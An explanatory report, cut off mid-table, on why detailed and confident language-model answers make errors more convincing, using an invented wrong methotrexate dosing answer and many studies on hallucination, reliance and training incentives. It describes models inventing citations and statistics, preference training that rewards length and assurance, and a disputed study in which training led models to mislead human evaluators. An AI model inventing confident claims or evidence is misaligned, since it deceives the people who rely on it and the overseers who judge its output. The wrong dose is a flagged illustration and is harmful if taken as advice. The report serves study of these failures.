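# Why detailed, confident AI answers make errors more convincing when the stakes are high

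## The claim and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read just like the rest. False or invented content that a model presents as fact is commonly called a hallucination. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards institute's guide to the risks of these systems, uses the word "confabulation" and attributes part of the danger to how the content is presented. People often believe false content because it sounds confident, and invented reasoning or citations can mislead them further. This report examines a slightly stronger claim, that long, specific, assured answers make errors more convincing than short or hesitant answers would, and that this matters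 most where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

### A wrong dose, written twice

Suppose someone with rheumatoid arthritis has just been prescribed methotrexate and asks a chatbot how to take it. Here are two answers, invented for illustration and both dangerously wrong.

> Take 7.5 mg once a day.

Methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis is taken once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can be fatal. This example of a false AI answer supports the wrong schedule with a plausible mechanism, an invented trial result and an invented guideline: "The dose is 7.5 mg once a day. Methotrexate blocks an enzyme that cells need to multiply, and because the kidneys clear most of the drug within 24 hours, a daily dose keeps its effect steady. In trials, daily dosing reduced joint swelling in 68% of patients, and the 2022 Continental Rheumatology Guideline recommends it as the standard starting schedule."

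People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week. PSQH's *Call to Action*, an article on preventing accidental daily dosing, gives 7.5 mg a week as an example of a low dose. Taking that amount every day, as both answers say to, would be seven times the intended weekly dose. In *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), the British medicines regulator counted 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing since 2006, and noted that some overdoses had been fatal. The European regulator EMA notes that some cancer regimens use daily methotrexate, so a daily schedule would seem plausible even to a reader who knew a little about the drug.

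### Length, detail, assurance and reasons

The two answers contain the same central error. Everything around it differs, in at least four ways that people tend to lump together.

A claim is one statement in an answer that somebody can check separately and find true or false. The short answer contains one claim, and the long answer contains about six: the schedule, the enzyme, the kidneys, the steady effect, the 68% and the guideline. The statements about the enzyme and the kidneys are roughly true, and the others are wrong or made up. This way of counting follows *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long texts that splits them into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. *CREDENCE* (2026) limits a claim to one independently verifiable assertion. Neither rule settles every case. *She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986* could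 count as one claim or as three, and *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages of 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography from two splitting methods. Claim counts can therefore be compared safely when one method has split all the answers, but much less safely across studies.

Detail is the number of specific claims, figures, names and sources in an answer. Longer answers usually contain more detail, but not always. A chatbot could spend three sentences praising the question and stressing the importance of taking medicines correctly, and then give the daily dose. That answer would be long but contain hardly any detail. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure called information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The paper's automated counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional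 fact-checkers, so people and software can roughly agree on how much detail a text contains.

Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds, regardless of how much detail it gives. "It is definitely 7.5 mg a day" sounds sure but contains almost no detail, and a paragraph full of figures can begin with "I am not certain, but". Model confidence is the probability that the model itself assigns to its answer, which the reader usually does not see. Wording is a poor guide to that probability. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models attach the same hedging phrases to substantially different internal confidence levels from one set of questions to another. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word hallucination for confident errors, so a wrong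 answer worded "possibly once a day, but I am unsure" would not count as one.

Finally, an answer may come with reasons or sources. An explanation means the reasons given with an answer, whether or not the model used them to reach it. A model can produce reasons on request for an answer it has already picked. For example, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the multiple-choice option to which the model gave the highest probability, then prompted the model again to explain it.

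The same experiments show how hard it is to vary only one of these things. Steyvers and colleagues crossed three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths, which separates confidence from length. But their shortest responses, with a median of nine words, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", while the longer ones also gave reasons. If readers believe a 34-word response more than a nine-word one, the cause may be the added length or the reasons.

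### What readers believe, report and do

"Convincing" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to persuasion, trust or reliance. Persuasion is a change in belief. To measure it, Hackenburg and colleagues ask people how far they agree with a statement, then compare those who talked with a persuasive chatbot to a control group who did not. Trust is an attitude that people report, typically on a rating scale. Reliance is what people do, such as whether they take the pill, file the brief or change their answer. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes this attitude from behaviour, following earlier work by Lee and See on automation. The two can differ, since someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experimental papers and argue that trust ratings are no substitute for observing what people do.

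*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured all three. Students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant and saw the correct solution after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. On a fifth question it disagreed with them again, and 61% adopted its answer. Their confidence moved about 19 percentage points towards it. Yet when asked how likely they would be to follow such advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. The students had felt unsure about the fifth question from the start, so some of them would have switched anyway (the researchers' chance baseline averaged 40%). Even so, someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that these students had learned to ignore the assistant.

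The 61% measures reliance, not overreliance, because the assistant was right for about half the participants on that last question. Overreliance means acting on or agreeing with an AI answer that is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) quotes this definition along with a stricter one, which also requires that the person would have chosen better alone. The stricter version fits badly here because a patient who has no idea how often to take methotrexate might not have done better alone, and an overdose caused by a wrong AI answer is just as dangerous either way. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting an answer that is right.

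### Calibration and discrimination

Belief in an answer can go wrong in two ways, and an example shows the difference. A chatbot answers ten questions, six correctly and four incorrectly, and three readers estimate the probability that each answer is right.

| Reader | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
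| Ana | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| Carla | 95% | 85% | 37 points | 1.0 |

Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches how often the answers are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by confidence and finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Ana's answers all have 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, so her error is zero. Carla has a gap of 5 points on six answers and 85 points on four, so her error is 37 points.

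Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average level of trust. Steyvers and colleagues measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues show that perfect calibration is possible with no discrimination, using a case just like Ana's in which every answer gets 60% confidence.

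If all three readers act on every answer they think is more likely right than wrong, they act on all ten, including the four bad ones. Carla only needs to become more sceptical of every answer, because she already doubts the bad ones more than the good ones. But telling Ana or Ben to be more sceptical would at some point make them reject the six good answers along with the four bad ones. Showing that a warning lowered trust therefore does not show that it helped.

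### The argument in five premises

With these terms the claim becomes an argument that evidence can damage at particular points.

1. Every claim added to an answer adds a chance of error. This would fail if models added only claims that were almost never wrong. It would also lose much of its force if writing out the details led models to a better central answer, so that a long reply contained more small slips but fewer wrong doses.

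2. Models add detail that they cannot support. The contrary finding would be that their answers grow vaguer as their knowledge thins out, with fewer figures, names and citations on obscure questions than on familiar ones.

3. Readers believe detailed, assured answers more than brief or hesitant ones. Testing this means holding the answer fixed and varying its length, detail or tone. If belief stayed put, or fell because readers found the long version suspicious or tiresome, the premise would be wrong.

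4. They do so for wrong answers as well as right ones. Detail might instead give errors away. The long methotrexate answer offers a pharmacist six places to notice that something is off, and the short one offers a single place. If discrimination rose with detail, more detail would be a protection.

5. Checking does not catch enough of the errors. The evidence against this would be readers who look up more when there is more to look up (a named guideline is easier to search for than a bare dose), or a verification prompt that removes most wrong answers without costing many right ones. A verification prompt is an instruction to check an answer. It may address the reader, like the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which one of the studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested on medical students. Or it may address the model, which then reviews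 its own text.

One premise can be false while another is true. If models stopped adding invented details to their answers, the long methotrexate answer would lose its percentage and its guideline, but readers might still find a wrong dose more believable next to a true sentence about enzymes than on its own.

The premises also don't establish that detail does harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and fuller answers raise the share that readers accept from 60% to 80%, for right and wrong answers alike. Readers now accept 18 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. The extra detail leaves them worse off only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

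### What high stakes change

A high-stakes setting is one in which acting on a wrong answer can cause serious harm to health, liberty, money or safety. NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are, so a rare error can still account for most of the risk if its consequences are bad enough. A wrong answer about methotrexate, for example, can do far more harm than one about film trivia. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists high-stakes errors among the main risks of overreliance.

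Readers may also be more exposed on serious questions because the correction comes late. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues learned the right answer within minutes. When participants received no such feedback, they adopted the position of a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently accurate one. A patient taking methotrexate every day is closer to the participants without feedback, at least until symptoms start.

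People have reason to take more care when more depends on the answer, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and offered them deliberately wrong AI advice. In one of their studies, participants who stood to gain 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer more often, 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people with the same money at stake and no AI declined 41% of the time.

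Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the reverse. Fifty-two participants diagnosed an imaginary bone disease from pictures, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The group who read that the disease was life-threatening, and who had a larger bonus to lose, took longer to decide and followed the wrong advice more often. Johnson suggests that people who could not verify their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. The sample is small and the effect modest, so I would not put much weight on the direction of the effect, but another study also found that people tried harder without judging much better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for good performance on four classic reasoning problems, with no AI involved. Response times rose by 40% and performance hardly improved.

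## More claims mean more chances of error and more to check

An answer is entirely true only if every claim in it is true, so adding a claim can lower the chance of an entirely true answer but never raise it. People often break this rule, called the conjunction rule of probability. In the Linda experiment, for example, many rated a detailed description of a woman as more probable than a simpler one that it contained. If each of *n* claims independently has a chance *p* of being false, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When each claim is 98% likely to be true, an answer with 5 claims is entirely true about 90% of the time, compared with 67% for 20 claims and 36% for 50.

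The claims in the longest answer are just as reliable as those in the shortest. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) uses the formula to separate how often individual statements are wrong from how likely someone reading a whole memo is to meet a wrong one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) notes that error rates are far lower per claim than per answer, because most answers contain many claims. It reports that 93.9% of the model's ChatGPT answers had no errors when it could search the web, and 88.0% when it could not.

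*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial requests, sorted the answers of one model, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. The share of answers containing a false or unverified claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of claims that were false or unverified stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. Length may not be the whole cause, because questions that call for long answers may differ in other ways.

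### When errors come in clusters

Real errors are not independent. Suppose a model confuses two people with the same name in one answer out of 50, gets everything in that answer wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Then 98% of its claims are true and 98% of its answers are wholly true, however long they are. At the other extreme, no answer has more than one error. The table gives the share of wholly true answers in each case when 98% of claims are true.

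| Claims per answer | All errors in a few answers | Independent errors | At most one error per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% | 60% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% | 0% |

Assuming that errors are independent gives close to the lowest estimate of how many answers will be flawless. When errors cluster, there are usually more flawless answers than the formula predicts, but some answers are much worse.

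Errors within a single answer can cluster only weakly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write short biographies and found that a claim was only slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), with no detectable effect on later claims. They also planted errors in opening sentences, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. After the first sentence, 91.2% of claims were accurate, compared with 90.8% when the opening was unchanged.

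Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found stronger links between earlier and later errors on tasks with a single correct output, such as multiplying matrices or writing code. Across more than 50 models, errors inserted earlier in an output made later ones more likely, and length separately reduced accuracy to a limited extent. A date of birth has little bearing on which films an actor made, which may be why early errors in the biographies had so little effect on later claims.

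Errors cluster more strongly by question. In every system that *AgenticFinBench* tested, the worst-affected 10% of questions accounted for 38% to 93% of the false or unverified claims. In OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT traffic with browsing, the o3 model got 12.7% of claims wrong and made an average of 7.7 correct claims per answer, or nearly nine claims in all. If errors were independent, about 70% of answers would contain at least one, but OpenAI found a major error in only 22%. Clustering explains some of the gap and errors too minor to count as major explain the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

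### A wrong conclusion or a wrong detail

If an answer about methotrexate makes 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong but only a 2% chance that the dose is wrong. Adding side details raises the chance of an error somewhere in the answer without changing the chance that the dose is wrong. Some of those details matter too, because although a wrong year for a trial is harmless, a wrong threshold for kidney function could hurt someone.

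Long answers can also get central points wrong. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which grades AI research agents on weighted lists of points, classes an answer as centrally wrong if it misses one of the most valuable points. Such errors made up a large share of every model's failures. An answer can also reach a sound conclusion despite a faulty step. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of insurance decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged whether a contract excluded an expense in 44% of the relevant property cases. The rate was also 44% among cases where it reached the right decision despite some error in applying the rules.

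An overall impression of an answer's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of its parts. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared ratings of whole medical answers with judgements of their separate sections. Most answers with the highest possible average accuracy rating had an error in at least one section.

The share of answers flagged depends heavily on how strictly the checker defines an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, and found that changing only the review standard could raise the share of notes flagged from 28% to 97%. The conjunction rule also applies to false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about a third of 20-claim answers that contain no errors.

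### Scoring long answers claim by claim

For the 2023 paper *FActScore*, people and software split AI-written biographies into individual facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The biographies were only about 110 to 155 words long on average, but contained 26 to 41 facts each. Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The share ranged from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and facts late in a biography were less accurate than early ones.

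The score gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong dose would lower it no more than a wrong birthplace. It also measures only precision, the share of claims that are right, so a model can raise its score by writing less. LongFact, a 2024 test described in *HalluLens* (2025), uses an automatic checker called SAFE to compare claims with search results instead of Wikipedia. It also measures recall, or how much of the wanted information an answer supplies. Its combined score, F1@K, gives full marks for recall once an answer contains K supported facts, where K reflects the length that people prefer. With K set at 20, an answer with five claims, all true, scores 40%, while an answer with 22 claims, two of them false, scores 95%. That seems fair for an encyclopedia entry but less fair for instructions on taking a drug.

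Low recall can reduce the scores of strong systems on hard questions. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments, without access to the reviews. The best agent's combined score was 0.337 out of 1. True statements also lowered precision if the relevant review did not support them, so the score does not mean that two-thirds of the claims were false.

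Some graders now adjust scores for length. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, long answers have more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) therefore deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and gives shorter answers a matching bonus.

### What happens to accuracy as answers lengthen

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words, changing only the requested length. The share of accurate claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Their automatic checker disagreed with human judges on 11% of claims, which is more than either drop. But the same checker scored every length, so its mistakes would explain the drop only if they became more common in longer answers.

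The added length contributes more to the increase in false claims than the drop in accuracy does. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one and 1.7 times the error rate, so it has between eight and nine times as many false claims. If accuracy had held steady, it would still have five times as many.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. Planted errors did little damage to later text, as described above. The amount of preceding text also had little effect. Accuracy in a 200-word section on someone's career hardly changed when the section before it grew from 100 to about 400 words. But accuracy did fall when the model had to write more about one topic. It was 82.5% when the model wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate request, 400 on their personal life.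 It was 85.4% when each request covered both topics at 200 words apiece. The researchers call this "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and then fills the remaining space with guesses.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared one-sentence, ordinary and detailed answers to 50 questions, with source documents supplied. The one-sentence answers were more faithful to the documents, but the gap reversed after a statistical adjustment for length. That adjustment doesn't help someone reading a detailed answer, who still meets every unsupported claim in it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini covered nearly as many of the relevant facts as any model tested while making far fewer claims per fact, so good coverage doesn't always require a long answer.

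Newer models make far fewer errors per claim. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* lists an error rate of 1.0% for GPT-5 on the FActScore questions, compared with 5.7% for o3. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in five fields, including law and tax. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that factual error rates on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts were roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another substantial fall on conversations in which users had flagged errors.

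Longer answers can cancel out a lower error rate. If the error rate per claim falls from 2% to 0.8% but the answer grows from 20 claims to 50, the chance that it contains no errors stays at about 67%. That did not happen on HealthBench, at least, where GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's and scored higher.

### Is detail evidence of knowledge?

People who know a subject can supply names and figures that others often can't, so it seems reasonable to believe a detailed answer more than a bare one. How much more depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true answers that contain such detail divided by the share of false answers that do.

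In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 800 are true. If 90% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones are detailed, there are 720 detailed true answers and 160 detailed false ones. A detailed answer is then true 82% of the time, barely above the 80% rate for all answers. A reader who assumes that only 30% of false answers are detailed would expect 720 detailed true answers and 60 detailed false ones, and so would be 92% confident in a detailed answer.

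The same reader underestimates how often brief answers are true. Of the 120 brief answers, 80 (67%) are true, but the reader's assumption implies 80 out of 220 (36%).

The assumption works better for people. A human liar has to invent each detail, remember it and keep it consistent with the rest of the story, and each detail gives a listener something to check. A liar who is caught can lose a job or a friendship. A language model produces a false percentage the same way as a true one, and it has little to remember because it can refer back to its earlier text. At GPT-5.2's launch price of $14 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), a 30-token sentence costs about 0.04 cents, whether it is true or false. The company selling the model may lose customers over errors, but that doesn't make an invented guideline harder for the model to write than a real one.

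The amount of detail in a model's answer can still give some information about its reliability. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) studied a system that judges whether each step of its reasoning is reliable before it answers. When the researchers changed some of these judgements from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change shortened them. Length followed the judgements even when the researchers had made them wrong, so a long answer from such a system is good evidence only if its judgements are good.

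Comparisons between models can also make length look more informative than it is. In *Legal Research Bench*, models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 ranked second in accuracy with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at about 2,320 words. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Much of the models' extra text was headings, undisputed points and background that the question did not require.

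### What a few checks can find

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and one is false. A reader who checks four at random has a 20% chance of finding it, and needs to check 18 for a 90% chance. If a five-claim answer had one false claim, four checks would find it 80% of the time. Finding no errors in four checks is also less reassuring than it feels. If each claim is independently 98% likely to be true, confirming four raises the chance that the whole 20-claim answer is true from 67% to only 72%, because 16 claims remain unchecked.

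Random checks work far better when much of an answer is invented. If ten of the 20 claims are false, four checks will find at least one 96% of the time. The long methotrexate answer has four false claims out of six, so two random checks would expose it 93% of the time. Detail can therefore help a sceptical reader, but checking the dose itself would catch the dangerous error in one step, whether the answer is long or short. A reader who looks up the enzyme, confirms that it is real and stops there has learned almost nothing about the dose. *IUQ* (2026) found that models were more likely to mix true and fabricated claims when writing about lesser-known people.

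Checking every claim takes time and money. Human checking for *FActScore* cost $4 per biography at $15 to $25 an hour, or roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE, it took about 29 minutes and 49 cents per answer, while their own checker took seven minutes and 7 cents.

Choosing the right claims to check saves much of that effort. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an AI checker had accepted. Where a second AI checker had disagreed, 27.3% of the claims were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random. A reader with a single answer has no second checker, and the model's own probabilities may not help much either. Amit and colleagues found that these probabilities often failed to separate right from wrong for single items, though they did better for whole lines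 of output. The errors that got past the first cardiology checker would also be hard to spot by eye. For example, one answer put the threshold for a rapid atrial rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

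## Why language models write specific, assured answers when they do not know

The long methotrexate answer names a "2022 Continental Rheumatology Guideline" that does not exist. A language model can write such a name without any intention to deceive, because the words fit the surrounding text. This happens partly because of how models first learn to write and partly because of what developers reward afterwards.

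### Plausible words without a stored fact

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one of the more probable ones.

Suppose a language model is continuing the text "In trials, daily dosing reduced joint swelling in". Medical sentences that begin this way usually continue with a number, so numbers get most of the probability. If the training text reported one trial's result many times, that number will be much more likely than the others. Otherwise, many numbers will share the probability, and the model will still pick one. The reader sees the same "68%" whether its probability was 99% or 3%. The model can invent a citation in the same way, by combining a surname common in the field, a likely year and a typical journal title.

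In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for his dissertation title. All three gave a wrong title and year, and two named the wrong university.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Models write fluently because spelling and grammar follow patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can learn that a date belongs after "was born on" without learning which date. A sentence with the wrong date then reads as well as one with the right date.

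### Facts that the training text mentions once

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that some of these errors follow from pretraining itself, whatever the quality of the data. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model "accepts" any statement to which it gives more than a threshold probability. If the training text contains no errors, then:

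error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. Take a birthday that the training text never mentions. There are two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 possible errors. A model that always names a date can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold for accepting an answer, which is one divided by the number of possible errors, or 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. Since δ is zero, the formula puts the error rate at 99.5% or more, and random guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time.

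A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text badly, and pretraining rewards a close match.

The same theory gives a rough estimate of how many facts a model will lack. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning builds on Alan Turing's idea that a sample with many items that appear only once has probably missed many others. National capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

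Citations fit the theory less well. Most publications are mentioned several times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *Innovation* (2026) points to a limit of the original framework, which defines truth only by the source documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it is true. The later papers avoid this problem by allowing any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

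These results apply to models straight after pretraining. Chatbots go through further training, which could in principle teach them to decline to answer whenever they are unsure.

### How preference training rewards length and assurance

Much of that further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. In the usual version, if two answers score R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂), so a one-point lead implies a 73% chance. The language model then writes new answers, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

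This procedure checks the facts only if the raters do. If they choose longer answers slightly more often, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that much of the gain in reward from training came from longer answers. They trained small models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and software-generated preferences for conversations. On the general questions, average length rose from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on the general questions, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the answers were similar enough in length to compare, but a more restrained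 version of the training, which changed length less, still left only 15%.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while a model given ordinary preference training beat it in 58%. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may favour long answers.

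Raters chose the longer of two answers to general questions only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so training had amplified a slight preference. Removing the imbalance from the technical data produced shorter answers that the judges preferred, which shows that preference training does not have to lengthen answers. Some recent models have become briefer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on health questions. Singhal and colleagues measured the length of answers, not whether they were true, and a longer answer may be more informative.

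Raters can reward confidence in the same way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of models' reluctance to express uncertainty, measured how often people relied on answers with different opening words. People never relied on answers that began "I am not confident, maybe it's", but they relied on 64% of those that began "I believe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages suggest only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little, but the gap between doubt and certainty is very large. If raters react like this when they choose between answers, a reward model will learn to score hedged answers lower, even when the hedge is warranted.

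### Wrong answers that are harder to reject

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and gave arguments for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' output from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

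Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted far more of the later answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model built on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
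| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent as much time on the later answers as on the earlier ones. Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case the trained model backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended because nobody had told the models to mislead or designed a reward for it.

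Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they describe their counter-evidence as "not comprehensive". If they are right, the original study shows that training on a flawed reward can produce more convincing errors, but not that ordinary preference training does. I would treat the percentages as a warning about what can happen, not as an estimate for commercial chatbots.

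### Why guessing raises test scores

Kalai and colleagues also attribute these answers to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a small chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Guessing an unknown birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

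A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the expected score of a guess is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). "I don't know" scores zero in every row of this table.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score, unknown birthday | Expected score, 60% chance | Expected score, 80% chance |
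|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Such tests reward specific answers as well as guesses. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true answer about Kalai's birthday, but it earns nothing on a test that requires the exact date, while "September 30" has a chance of earning the point. The same incentive can apply to long answers. If a marking scheme gives points for expected items and deducts nothing for false ones, each extra claim might raise the score without any risk of lowering it.

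Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers out of ten, giving an unhelpful answer 3 or 4 and a fair one with some invented content 5 or 6.

Accuracy scores can hide how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

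In a rerun for the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. When told in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost stopped declining to answer, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. That is about six more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

### What recent models do, and what the argument leaves open

In February 2026, the same researchers tested four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. These approximate percentages follow from the published scores, and each cell gives the result without the safeguard, then with it.

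| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
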